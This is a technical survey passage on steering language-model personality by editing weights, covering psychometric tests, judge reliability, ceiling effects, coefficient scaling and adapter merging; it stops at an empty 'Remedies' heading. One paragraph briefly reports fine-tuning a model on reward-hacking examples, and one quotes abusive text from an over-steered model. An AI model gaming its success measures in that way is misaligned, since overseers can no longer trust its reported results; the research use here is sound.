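TRAIT is a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. According to Inspect Evals, the UK institute's collection of tests, its makers started from the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on darker traits, then expanded the items into real-world situations. The model picks one of several lettered responses instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a habit of saying yes should matter much less. The Qwen team used a 1,600-question version, which separated high-end from low-end adapters in the right direction on all five traits. Its agreeableness score also correlated at 0.82 with the adapters' positions on the Warmth factor in the weights.

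*Persona Cartography* relies on TRAIT for much of its evidence, since the team ran its full set of judge-scored tests only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers acknowledge several ways the test can fail. Many questions suit a person better than an AI assistant, and a model that has become wordy may not answer with a single letter. A very neurotic model might even understate its neuroticism in its answers because it rates the trait as bad. When the team tried its method on a model trained only on pre-1930 text, the model answered with digits instead of letters, so the researchers had to drop every multiple-choice test.

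### How much the wording matters

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) gave models ten versions of each of three tests. They reworded the items in two standard questionnaires without changing their meaning. In the third test, where a judge scored free replies, they varied the questions but kept them about the same trait. Llama-3-8B's average neuroticism out of 100 was 42.5 on one questionnaire (standard deviation across versions 10.4), 30.6 on the other (8.9) and 12.1 in the judged replies (3.1).

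On a five-point scale, those deviations are about 0.42, 0.36 and 0.12. The smallest change Sun and colleagues found in their interviews was a 0.37-point fall in neuroticism, from 2.57 to 2.20. Rewording alone could produce a change of that size on either questionnaire, but probably not in judged replies, which are closer to the interview method. But for extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, judged replies varied more than either questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 15.3. Sun and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which shows how much the model's answers vary at random but not how much they depend on the questions.

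Ma and colleagues propose measuring a trait from the model's internal signals. They record these signals under a prompt that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one, then locate the neutral signals on the line between the other two. This gives a score between a judge's ratings for the two extremes. The standard deviation never exceeded 2.5 for the Qwen and Llama models. Consistent scores can still be wrong, however, and these depend on the judge's ratings of both extremes.

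### Counting words

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to introduce itself in 300 words and ran the text through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as positive tone or friendship. They chose five categories for each trait from earlier research and averaged them:

$$s=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{f_i-\min f_i}{\max f_i-\min f_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the text's figure for category $i$, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the texts being compared. If the share of positive words in those texts ranges from 2% to 6%, a text with 5% gets 0.75 for that category.

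Word counts don't depend on a judge's opinion, but these scores are hard to interpret. The extraversion and neuroticism scores share two of their five word categories, tentative words and words of certainty, so a model that hedges more will tend to score higher on both. The agreeableness formula adds words for negative emotion just as it adds its other categories, so gloomier text counts as more agreeable, unless the researchers reversed that category without mentioning it.

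The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. When Sun and colleagues set all five traits at once, the intended strengths correlated with interview scores at 0.83 for prompting and 0.65 for their best merging method. With word counts, the correlations were 0.29 for prompting and 0.30 for merging, so prompting no longer had an advantage. Sun and colleagues treat the word counts as evidence of expressed behaviour, but the counts come from self-introductions, in which the model is still describing itself.

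### Model judges

A judge model can score personality traits in replies to ordinary requests that don't mention personality. *Persona Cartography* used a judge with a scale from −4 to 4 and calibrated it against what its abstract calls a "human-validated panel". This checks the judge against people only indirectly, so errors in validating the panel or calibrating the judge could carry over into the trait scores.

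A check of the judge against human ratings is easier to pass when the texts differ widely. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. For the trait "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29. This shows that the judge can tell plainly evil text from plainly harmless text, but not that a rise from 55 to 65 means anything. A small change in a vector's strength may well produce differences of that size.

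Judges also differ in how generously they score. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) used two judges from different companies to measure how well systems adapted to users with different personalities. The judges disagreed on absolute scores but ranked the ten traits almost identically by how much a system gained from knowing the user's trait (rank correlation 0.92). This suggests that a change in one judge's scores is more trustworthy than their absolute level. Knowing the trait improved adaptation by 2.72 points on a five-point scale for extraverted users, but by at most 0.35 for introverted, emotionally stable or closed users. The paper concludes that systems rarely adjust to quieter people. The judges may also have noticed restraint less readily than enthusiasm, and if both did, their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

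For the Qwen adapters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers to 24 open-ended prompts from 1 to 7 on each trait, without being told which adapter had produced them. *Behaviour and interventions*, the project's index of these tests, reports that the team scored 7,200 answers this way and measured the judge's reliability. A judge can be reliable and still be wrong, for example if it consistently scores tidy formatting as conscientiousness. The team also had to redo three sets of experiments after leaving the model's reasoning mode on by mistake, and about 59% of the answers in the corrected set break off mid-sentence at the length limit.

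### Ceilings

A model that already scores 4.24 out of 5 can gain at most 0.76 points. *Persona Cartography* accounts for this by dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The table applies this method to the interview scores that Sun and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Trait | Unmodified model | Trained high (share of room) | Trained low (share of room) |
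|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 (100%) | 2.06 (67%) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 (92%) | 2.02 (62%) |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 (76%) | 1.95 (47%) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 (59%) | 1.33 (90%) |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 (74%) | 2.20 (24%) |

Training for high openness changed the score much less than training for low openness (0.76 points against 2.18). But the high-openness score reached the top of the scale, so the test can't measure how much further the trait might have gone. Expressing each change as a share of the room available on the scale also has a drawback, because it magnifies noise near the ceiling. For openness, an error of 0.1 points is 13% of the room above the starting score but only 3% of the room below it.

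Researchers can also wrongly blame a ceiling for a weak result. Unmodified Qwen3.5-4B scored 5.7 out of 7 for conscientiousness, and the team at first thought this high starting score explained the weak effect of its averaged high-conscientiousness adapters. The team withdrew that explanation after a dedicated adapter raised the score by 35% of the remaining distance to 7.

### What a model claims and what it does

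Several studies have compared models' answers about themselves with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that the two diverge. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and tested 25 models on four traits. A model's self-rating often failed to predict how it ranked against the other models in the scenarios, even though the scenarios were closely based on the questionnaire statements.

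*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that how well a model's self-reports match its behaviour depends on the questionnaire and the setting. With a fine-grained questionnaire and a task in the same session, self-reports predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. The Big Five did roughly ten times worse. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they predicted honesty calibration almost as well as before. Seeing its earlier answers may therefore have helped a model act consistently with them in the sycophancy task.

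For weight-edited models, the most direct evidence again comes from the Qwen project. Across 100 adapters, the questionnaire and the judge's scores correlated at 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. Questionnaire neuroticism and judged emotional stability correlated at −0.23, and a negative correlation is expected there because the two traits are opposites. Yes-saying probably explains part of this poor match, and the judge's errors may also contribute. A questionnaire score alone is therefore weak evidence that a vector has changed a model's behavior.

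Training can widen the gap. The self-reflection stage in *Persona Cartography* trains self-description, which is close to what a questionnaire tests. In the Qwen project, adding this stage inflated self-reports only slightly, moving them 0.019 further in the trained direction.

### Training and testing with the same words

A model that learned only to call itself outgoing would do well on a questionnaire that asks "Are you outgoing, sociable?" A judge's ratings can mislead too. *Persona Cartography* measured the same five traits that its training instructions described, so if the teacher model and the judge share a stereotype of an extravert, such as someone who uses many exclamation marks, the vector can score highly by reproducing that stereotype.

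As a precaution, *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* kept the trait's name out of both answers in each training pair. This removes the most obvious clue but leaves the teacher's stereotypes of the trait. Stronger tests measure behavior that the training never described, such as how often a model apologizes when it was right.

Trait scales can also miss changes outside the traits they measure. The Qwen team fine-tuned one model on examples of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and another on matched honest examples. The judge's Big Five scores for the two models did not differ significantly, though the 24 prompts may have offered little opportunity to cheat.

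## Can the strength of a trait be set by scaling its vector?

Raising the coefficient of a personality vector usually strengthens the trait, at least until the trait's score nears the end of its scale. "Graded control" can mean three different things, so whether this counts as control depends on what the user needs.

Suppose a model scores 2.8 for extraversion, and coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 raise the score to 3.9, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8. This response is monotone, meaning that a larger coefficient never gives a lower score. It isn't linear, because the first step adds 1.1 points and the last adds only 0.1. A user who wants a score of 4.2 can still get close by measuring these scores and choosing a coefficient of about 0.75. Hitting a target therefore requires a known curve and repeatable scores, but the curve doesn't have to be linear.

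### Up to the trained strength and beyond

Sun and colleagues added each of their ten vectors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at twenty coefficients, from 0.1 to 2.0, which made 200 models. The coefficient and the trait's interview score correlated above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed similar patterns.

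A correlation that high is good evidence that the trait generally grows with the coefficient, but weaker evidence that it grows linearly. If a score rose steadily up to α = 1.2 and then stayed flat up to 2.0, its correlation with α over the twenty settings would still be 0.93.

The interview scores at α = 1 show that most of these responses must flatten. The last two columns of the table extrapolate to α = 2 along a straight line from the unmodified model's score through the score at α = 1.

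| Trait | Low vector, α = 1 | Unmodified | High vector, α = 1 | Low, straight line to α = 2 | High, straight line to α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 | −0.12 | 5.76 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 | 0.39 | 6.13 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.10 | 6.16 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 | −1.58 | 5.14 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.83 | 6.19 |

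If the ten lines continued at the same rate, all but those for low extraversion and low neuroticism would go beyond the ends of the five-point scale. For agreeableness, the most extreme scores in the sweep were only about 0.2 points beyond those at α = 1.

The text kept changing after the score had almost stopped. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At α = 2, it told the reader "you're just a pawn in my game" and promised to discard them like trash. The text went from selfish to abusive, although the score could fall by at most another third of a point. Sun and colleagues chose this example, but they also found that the trait's typical vocabulary and style became more pronounced as α increased.

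So extrapolation strengthens traits, at least up to twice the trained strength, but a five-point interview measures the size of the increase poorly. The effects of Wang and colleagues' style vectors were much closer to linear, perhaps because measures such as answer length have no fixed upper limit.

*Persona Cartography* reports that, in all six of its models, each adapter moves its trait "largely monotonically" with scale. A larger scale therefore usually moves the trait further, but this finding doesn't establish how much further, so anyone who wants a particular strength should still measure several settings. The evidence also relies more on multiple-choice questions for the other five models than for Llama.

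### Uneven effects in the two directions

The most detailed figures on how scaling a vector changes the strength of a trait come from the project that trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B. The team merged its adapters into five directions, one for each factor it had found in the weights, and added each direction to the model at positive and negative strengths. A judge then scored the replies from 1 to 7.

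The draft *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* gives the steering coefficient α in units of one adapter's length, which would make α = 2 as large as two adapters. Because of the error in steering strengths mentioned earlier, α = 2 actually adds a change the size of one adapter. According to Personality in weight space's *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, the code multiplied α by a reference length of 0.81, which left out the factor of 2 that scales these LoRA adapters in use. A real adapter is therefore about 1.62 long. *Behaviour* dates the audit that found the error to 8 September 2026, the same day as the draft, so the draft's wording is probably out of date.

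With the correction, α = 2 is comparable in size to Sun and colleagues' α = 1, so these results are not evidence about extrapolation. The comparison is approximate because each direction blends many adapters and nobody trained a model at that exact point.

The table combines the changes at α = ±2 from *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* with the straight-line slopes over the same range from *Behaviour*.

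| Direction | Scale judged | Change at α = −2 | Change at α = 2 | Slope per unit of α | Change the slope implies at ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 0.91 | ±1.8 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 1.02 | ±2.0 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 0.48 | ±1.0 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 0.50 | ±1.0 |
| Imagination | Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 0.81 | ±1.6 |

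Competence has the steepest slope, but the slope predicts the actual changes poorly. It implies a change of 2 points in either direction, whereas the judge's scores fell by 3.5 points and rose by only 0.7, about a third of the expected increase in conscientiousness.

The ceiling accounts for much of this, since the unmodified model scored 5.7 for conscientiousness and could rise by only 1.3 points but fall by 4.7. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), another of the project's pages, reports each change as a share of the room available. It uses slightly different directions, made by subtracting the average adapter for the low end of a trait from the average for the high end. On this measure, the changes in conscientiousness were fairly even, with a rise of 58% and a fall of 73%. For extraversion, agreeableness and intellect, the rise was larger than the fall.

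A lack of room to rise doesn't explain the results for emotional stability. Its score started at about 4.7, well below the maximum, but rose by only 25% of the range above that point and fell by 57% of the range below it. The Fearful withdrawal direction produced an even smaller gain, 0.2 points out of a possible 2.3 or so.

Another likely cause is that editing the weights in almost any direction makes the model look less capable. In the figures from *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, all eight edits aimed at traits other than conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness, by 8% to 42% of the distance from its starting score to the bottom of the scale. All eight edits aimed at traits other than intellect also lowered intellect. This general decline counteracts edits meant to raise either trait and strengthens the effect of edits meant to lower it. Part of the decline may itself be a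 ceiling effect, because a high starting score has more room to fall than to rise.

These side effects make scaling less useful for controlling a single trait. In eight of the ten cases, the intended trait changed most and in the right direction. The exceptions were the edit towards low extraversion, which lowered intellect slightly more than extraversion, and the edit towards emotional stability, which raised agreeableness slightly more than stability. *Behaviour* compares each factor direction's main effect with its average effect on the other four scales. The ratio was 10.1 for Warmth but only 1.1 for Fearful withdrawal, so scaling Fearful withdrawal changes the other scales, on average, about as much as its main one.

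### Asking for a number

None of these experiments tested whether a user can name a strength and get it. The obvious way to try is to read the coefficient off a curve. For an agreeableness score of 3 in Llama, a straight line between the unmodified model and the low-agreeableness model suggests adding the low vector at

$$\alpha=\frac{4.24-3}{4.24-1.33}\approx 0.43.$$

The user would then test the result and adjust. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, automate the choice in another way. They don't scale one finished vector but mix adapters saved at different moments of a single training run. Their traits come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that places people between four pairs of opposites, such as thinking and feeling. The method has five steps:

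1. **Train and save.** They fine-tune Qwen3-14B on answers that show one trait, say feeling, using a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They save a copy of the adapter after every training step.
2. **Score each copy.** The model answers 50 MBTI questions as if it were a human subject, on a scale from 1 to 5. A strong answer gives 2 points to the side it favours, a mild answer 1 point and a neutral answer none. The trait's score is its share of all points, as a percentage.
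3. **Choose ten.** They discard copies from stretches of training where the score jumps about, then pick ten whose scores are spread evenly between the lowest and the highest.
4. **Learn to mix.** A small neural network, the policy, takes a requested percentage and produces a probability distribution over sets of ten weights. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The program draws one set, adds the ten adapters together in those proportions and gives the resulting model the questions. The policy then learns to favour mixtures that score close to the request.
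5. **Use it.** A user enters a percentage, and the policy supplies the mixture.

The reward in step 4 is steep. If $d$ is the difference between the requested and the actual score, expressed as a fraction, the reward is

$$R=e^{-20|d|}+\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if } |d|<0.01,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 1.5 for an exact match but only 0.37 for a miss of 5 percentage points. With a gentler, linear reward, the average error on one trait rose from 4.95 to 7.08 points.

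Step 3 is necessary because a trait doesn't grow smoothly during training. The feeling score was 61% after three training steps and 51% after six. It reached about 96% by training step 38, but didn't gain the remaining few points until training step 119. Without the filter for unstable copies, the error on the same trait was 9.21 points.

The next table gives the results averaged over both ends of all four MBTI pairs. The error is the average distance between the requested and actual percentages, and the correlation is between the same two percentages.

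| Method | Average error (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 |
| Saved adapter with the nearest score | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Scaled vector, after Sun and colleagues | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| PISF, an earlier method of personality control | 19.08 | −0.02 |
| Prompts stating a percentage, Qwen3-14B (two versions) | 23.28 and 24.46 | 0.08 and 0.17 |
| Prompts stating a percentage, gpt-5-mini (two versions) | 22.39 and 14.97 | 0.04 and 0.35 |

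If the requested scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 50 would have an average error of 25. Prompting Qwen3-14B did hardly better than this baseline. All three methods that edit weights did much better, and Fusian had the lowest error for every trait. Its largest error was 11.88, on intuition. For that trait, the scaled vector's correlation was slightly negative (−0.15).

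The scaled vector's overall correlation of 0.62 is lower than the 0.9 that Sun and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. Sun and colleagues correlated the coefficient with the score. Chen and Pan correlated the requested score with the score obtained, using a different model, other traits and a self-rating questionnaire. Their result also depends on how they converted a requested percentage into a coefficient, which they describe as manual without explaining how they chose it. A fairer baseline would be a vector whose scores they had first measured at, say, twenty coefficients, but they report no such test.

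Fusian argues that a learned policy is needed because the relation between weights and personality isn't linear. The evidence is a simpler version of the method that mixes, in proportion, the two saved adapters whose scores fall on either side of the requested score. Its error was 10.02 points, about twice that of the full method on the same trait.

Nonlinear mixing can't be the whole explanation, though. Choosing the saved adapter with the nearest score involves no mixing, and it still missed by 12.87 points on the feeling trait. With an adapter saved at every step, there should be one close to most requests. Either an adapter's score varies considerably between tests, or many requests were outside the range the training run covered. Fusian can't extrapolate beyond that range because its weights are never negative and add up to 1.

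The percentage is also an odd measure of strength because it depends more on how consistently the answers favour one side than on how strongly they do. A model that leans mildly towards feeling on all 50 questions gets 50 points for feeling and none for thinking, while one that leans strongly on all 50 gets 100 points to none, and both score 100%.

A more serious problem is that Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire to reward the policy and to test it. Fusian was trained on this questionnaire for 20 rounds of 32 requests each, while the scaled vector and the prompts had no such training. Its low error shows that a program can learn to produce a requested questionnaire score, but not that the model's behaviour elsewhere changes by the requested amount. Questionnaire scores have often been poor predictors of behaviour.

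Chen and Pan give one example of behaviour outside the questionnaire. A user writes that they prepared for two weeks, ruined a presentation through nerves and feel like a failure. With feeling set to 20%, the model tells the user to analyse what went wrong and practise public speaking. At 50% it says that feeling bad is normal and suggests a break before reviewing the performance, and at 80% it offers sympathy and a hug but no plan. The three replies are in the right order, which is evidence that the feeling expressed increases with the requested percentage. A test of accuracy would need many replies and a judge who scored them without knowing that percentage.

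## What happens when several trait vectors are added at once?

A character has many traits, so giving a model a particular character usually means adding several vectors to the same weights:

$$\theta'=\theta+\sum_i\alpha_i\varphi_i.$$

Each vector $\varphi_i$ has its own coefficient $\alpha_i$. The result depends on how much each vector changes the other traits, and on whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

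### Side effects and interference

In a toy model, one parameter controls extraversion and another controls agreeableness, and each unit of a parameter adds one point of its trait. Suppose the extraversion vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the agreeableness vector is (0.3, 0.8). They overlap, with a cosine of 0.73, because each also contains some of the other trait. Adding both gives (1.3, 1.3), so the model gains 1.3 points of extraversion, 1.0 from the extraversion vector and 0.3 from the agreeableness vector.

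Side effects like these are easy to correct when the vectors' effects add, as they do here. A user who wants one more point of extraversion and no change in agreeableness can solve two equations to get coefficients of 1.23 and −0.77.

The correction stops working when one vector weakens or distorts the effect of another, which researchers call interference. Suppose one vector changes the matrices of a two-layer network by $P_1$ and $P_2$, and another changes them by $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The edited network computes

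$$(W_2+P_2+Q_2)(W_1+P_1+Q_1),$$

and multiplying this out gives two terms, $P_2Q_1$ and $Q_2P_1$, that neither vector produces alone. Trait scales cause a similar problem. Unmodified Llama scored 4.24 out of 5 for agreeableness in the interviews, so two vectors that each raise the score by half a point can't raise it by a whole point together.

### TIES and DARE

Sun and colleagues tried two standard methods for reducing interference, both of which alter the vectors before adding them. TIES has three steps, shown here on the vectors (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.3, −0.7, 0.1):

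1. **Trim.** Set the smallest entries of each vector to zero. Keeping three entries out of four leaves (0.8, 0, 0.5, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.3, −0.7, 0).
2. **Choose signs.** Add up the entries at each position and note the sign of the total. The totals are 1.2, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, so the signs are +, +, − and −.
3. **Merge.** At each position, average only the non-zero entries that have the chosen sign. The result is (0.6, 0.3, −0.7, −0.6).

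The plain average of the original vectors is (0.6, 0.1, −0.1, −0.25). In the third position, 0.5 and −0.7 nearly cancel in the average, whereas TIES keeps the −0.7 at full size and discards the first vector's 0.5. This could be a drawback for personality vectors that share a conversational component. That component pushes all of them in the same direction, so it tends to decide the sign, and a change that only one trait needs is more likely to be discarded.

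DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. With $p=0.5$, one random draw might delete the second and third entries of (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, −0.6), which leaves (1.6, 0, 0, −1.2). The average over many draws is the original vector. In a large matrix the random errors partly cancel, so the vector can keep most of its effect after a single draw.

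It isn't clear why DARE should help. Sun and colleagues suggest that thinned-out vectors interfere less, but DARE makes vectors less similar by adding noise to them and removes nothing that they share. When two vectors are thinned independently at $p=0.5$, only a quarter of their entries survive in both, but the product of each surviving pair is four times as large, so the expected dot product is unchanged. The vectors' squared lengths double, so a cosine of 0.3 falls to about 0.15.

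### Averaging adapters

As with other arithmetic on LoRA adapters, researchers must average the products $BA$, not the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ separately. Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2×2 matrix. The first is the column (1, 0) times the row (2, 0), and the second is the column (0, 1) times the row (0, 2). Averaging their products gives the identity matrix, but averaging the columns and rows separately and then multiplying them gives a matrix with 0.5 in every entry.

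| Calculation | Rows of the resulting matrix | Output for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the products | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 |
| Average the factors, then multiply | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The same, after reversing both signs in the second adapter | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, −0.5 |

Reversing the signs of both of the second adapter's factors doesn't change the adapter, but it does change the average of the factors, so averaging factors doesn't give a definite answer. Averaging the factors gives the same result as averaging their products if the adapters have the same $A$. The 134 Qwen adapters have nearly the same $A$ after their first stage of training, so the error would be small for them, but it may not be for adapters that started from different random numbers.

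The correct sum takes more storage than a single adapter. The sum of five rank-64 adapters can have a rank as high as 320, which doesn't fit into one rank-64 adapter. Placing the five $B$ matrices side by side and stacking the five $A$ matrices gives a larger adapter that holds the sum exactly.

### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues added vectors for all five traits at once. They chose either the high or the low vector for each trait, which gives 32 combinations, and tested each combination with the same coefficient (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4) for all five vectors, making 128 models in total. They didn't use larger coefficients because the models followed instructions less well once the five coefficients totalled more than 2. The table gives the correlation between each trait's coefficient (presumably with low vectors counted as negative) and its interview score. All columns but the last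 are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean | Mean for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| DARE | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES | 0.515 | 0.703 | 0.678 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| TIES and DARE | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.623 | 0.608 |

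A single vector gave a correlation above 0.9. Squaring the correlations shows how much of the variation in a trait's score comes from its own coefficient: over 80% for a single vector, but about 33% for plain addition of five and 42% with DARE. (Prompting did better than any of these on the interviews.)

TIES made no difference on Llama and made results worse on Qwen. DARE improved results on both and also raised the correlations with word counts, from 0.180 to 0.304 on Llama and from 0.192 to 0.242 on Qwen. Some of DARE's advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose settings for DARE and TIES by comparing correlations of this same kind, while plain addition had no such setting.

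Interference between the vectors probably doesn't explain all of the fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.575. The single-vector test used coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, while the combined test used only −0.4 to 0.4, and the same random scatter lowers a correlation more over a narrower range. If scores follow a straight line with equal scatter in both tests, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation from 0.9 to about 0.70.

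Side effects lower the correlation too, even if they add perfectly. Suppose each of the other four vectors moves a trait half as far as the trait's own vector does. The correlation would then be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\times0.5^2}}\approx0.71$$

without any scatter or interference.

Sun and colleagues blame the overlap between their vectors, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If the vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.3, we can treat each vector as a common part with 30% of its squared length plus a separate part of its own. Adding five vectors at 0.4 adds the common part at a total strength of 2.0, but each separate part only at 0.4. In the combined edit, the common part has length 1.10 and each separate part has length 0.33. So at a given coefficient, all 32 models received the same large change, whichever traits the researchers chose.

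### Do the effects add?

*Persona Cartography* reports a better result: its adapters combine "approximately additively". In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team added a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier together. The judge's scores for these two traits were close to those with each trait's adapter alone, though extraversion differed slightly. Scores for the other three traits were harder to predict. In another test, the team combined an openness amplifier and a neuroticism amplifier at various coefficients, some of them negative, and the two traits changed fairly independently.

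Independence and additivity are different properties, though. If the extraversion amplifier lowers conscientiousness on its own, additive effects would put the combined conscientiousness score below the suppressor's own score rather than close to it. Such side effects can be large. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* describes ten adapters that the Qwen project trained on Qwen3.5-4B using the trait descriptions from *Persona Cartography*. The table shows two of them, with each change given as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. The last row adds the two changes where both have the same sign.

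| Adapter | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion amplifier | +64% | +39% | −35% | −28% |
| Agreeableness amplifier | +7% | +60% | −26% | −27% |
| Both, if the effects add | +71% | +99% | −61% | −55% |

A perfectly additive mixture of these two would be sociable and kind, but also careless and dull. Each row is based on only 24 replies. The project's own mixtures used other directions, so nobody has checked the last row.

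*Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* describes the project's direct test. The team took the five trait directions described earlier (average high-end adapter minus average low-end adapter) and built ten mixtures: seven sums of two directions, one sum of three and two differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again scored the replies from 1 to 7 on all five traits. If $d_A$ is the list of five score changes that direction A causes, and $d_{A+B}$ the list for the mixture, the deviation from additivity is

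$$r=d_{A+B}-(d_A+d_B).$$

The table shows the length of $r$ divided by the length of the predicted change $d_A+d_B$. A value of 0 means the prediction was perfect, and a value of 1 means the error was as large as the predicted change. According to the corrected figures, α = 2 is the size of one adapter.

| Mixture | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion + agreeableness | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
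| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion + emotional stability | 0.53 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion + intellect | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness + emotional stability | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness + emotional stability | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion + agreeableness + intellect | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
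| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 1.46 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Agreeableness − intellect | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The median of the forty values is 0.53, from which *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* concludes that weight arithmetic doesn't provide independent controls for behaviour. The table gives little support for the further claim, on the project's companion page *Behaviour*, that sums compose while opposing mixtures don't. Extraversion minus conscientiousness clearly fails, but agreeableness minus intellect does about as well as many of the sums, and the largest deviation is in a sum.

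The 53% figure may be too high, because the team scaled every mixture to the length of a single direction. If two directions are perpendicular, each is then added at $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of its usual strength. A perfectly additive model would move by 71% of $d_A+d_B$, but the stated definition compares this movement with the full sum. If the team's program did the same, a perfectly additive model would have a deviation of 29%. General damage to the model would also inflate the figure. Most edits lower conscientiousness and intellect regardless of direction, and the prediction includes this damage once for each direction in the mixture, even though the whole mixture is only as long as one direction.

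The comparison with noise is also uncertain. The median deviation was 0.78 points, about 2.5 times the 0.32 points that the team attributes to the judge's inconsistency, based on repeated scores of the unmodified model. But $r$ combines four sets of scores: those of the mixture, its two parts and the unmodified model. If each set has an error of 0.32, the combined error is about 0.63, not far below the median deviation.

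The results at different strengths also suggest that noise or a scaling error contributes to the deviation. If the model's response were curved, doubling α should roughly double the deviation as a share of the predicted change. Noise would make that share fall, and a scaling error would leave it constant. In the table, the median share falls slightly, from 0.60 at α = ±1 to 0.51 at α = ±2.

### Why the two projects disagree

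The strength of the edits probably doesn't explain why the results differ. *Persona Cartography* added two whole adapters, while the Qwen mixtures were never larger than one, so interference should have been worse in *Persona Cartography*. The models differ in family and size (8 billion parameters against 4 billion). *Persona Cartography* also used adapters trained for each trait, whereas the Qwen directions are averages over many adjectives. For conscientiousness, a dedicated adapter had worked much better than the average. *Persona Cartography* calibrated its judge against a panel, while the Qwen scores come from 24 prompts, with many replies cut off mid-sentence.

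Different definitions of additivity are probably the main reason the results disagree. *Persona Cartography* tested two Llama adapters together and found that scores were predictable for the two traits the adapters were meant to change, but less so for the other three. The Qwen measure counts errors on all five traits equally, so the Llama mixture might not look very additive by that measure either. Computing $r$ for the Llama adapters, without rescaling the mixtures, would settle much of the dispute.

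*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* also includes a measurement that doesn't depend on a judge. The team gave the model a trait with a prompt, with an adapter, and with both, and recorded how far its internal signals moved in that trait's direction. Counting the prompt's effect as 1.00, the adapter alone moved them by 0.70 and the two together by 1.18, well short of the 1.70 that simple addition would give. The ceiling of a rating scale can't explain this shortfall. However, the test applied the same trait twice, and two different traits may interfere less.

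### Remedies

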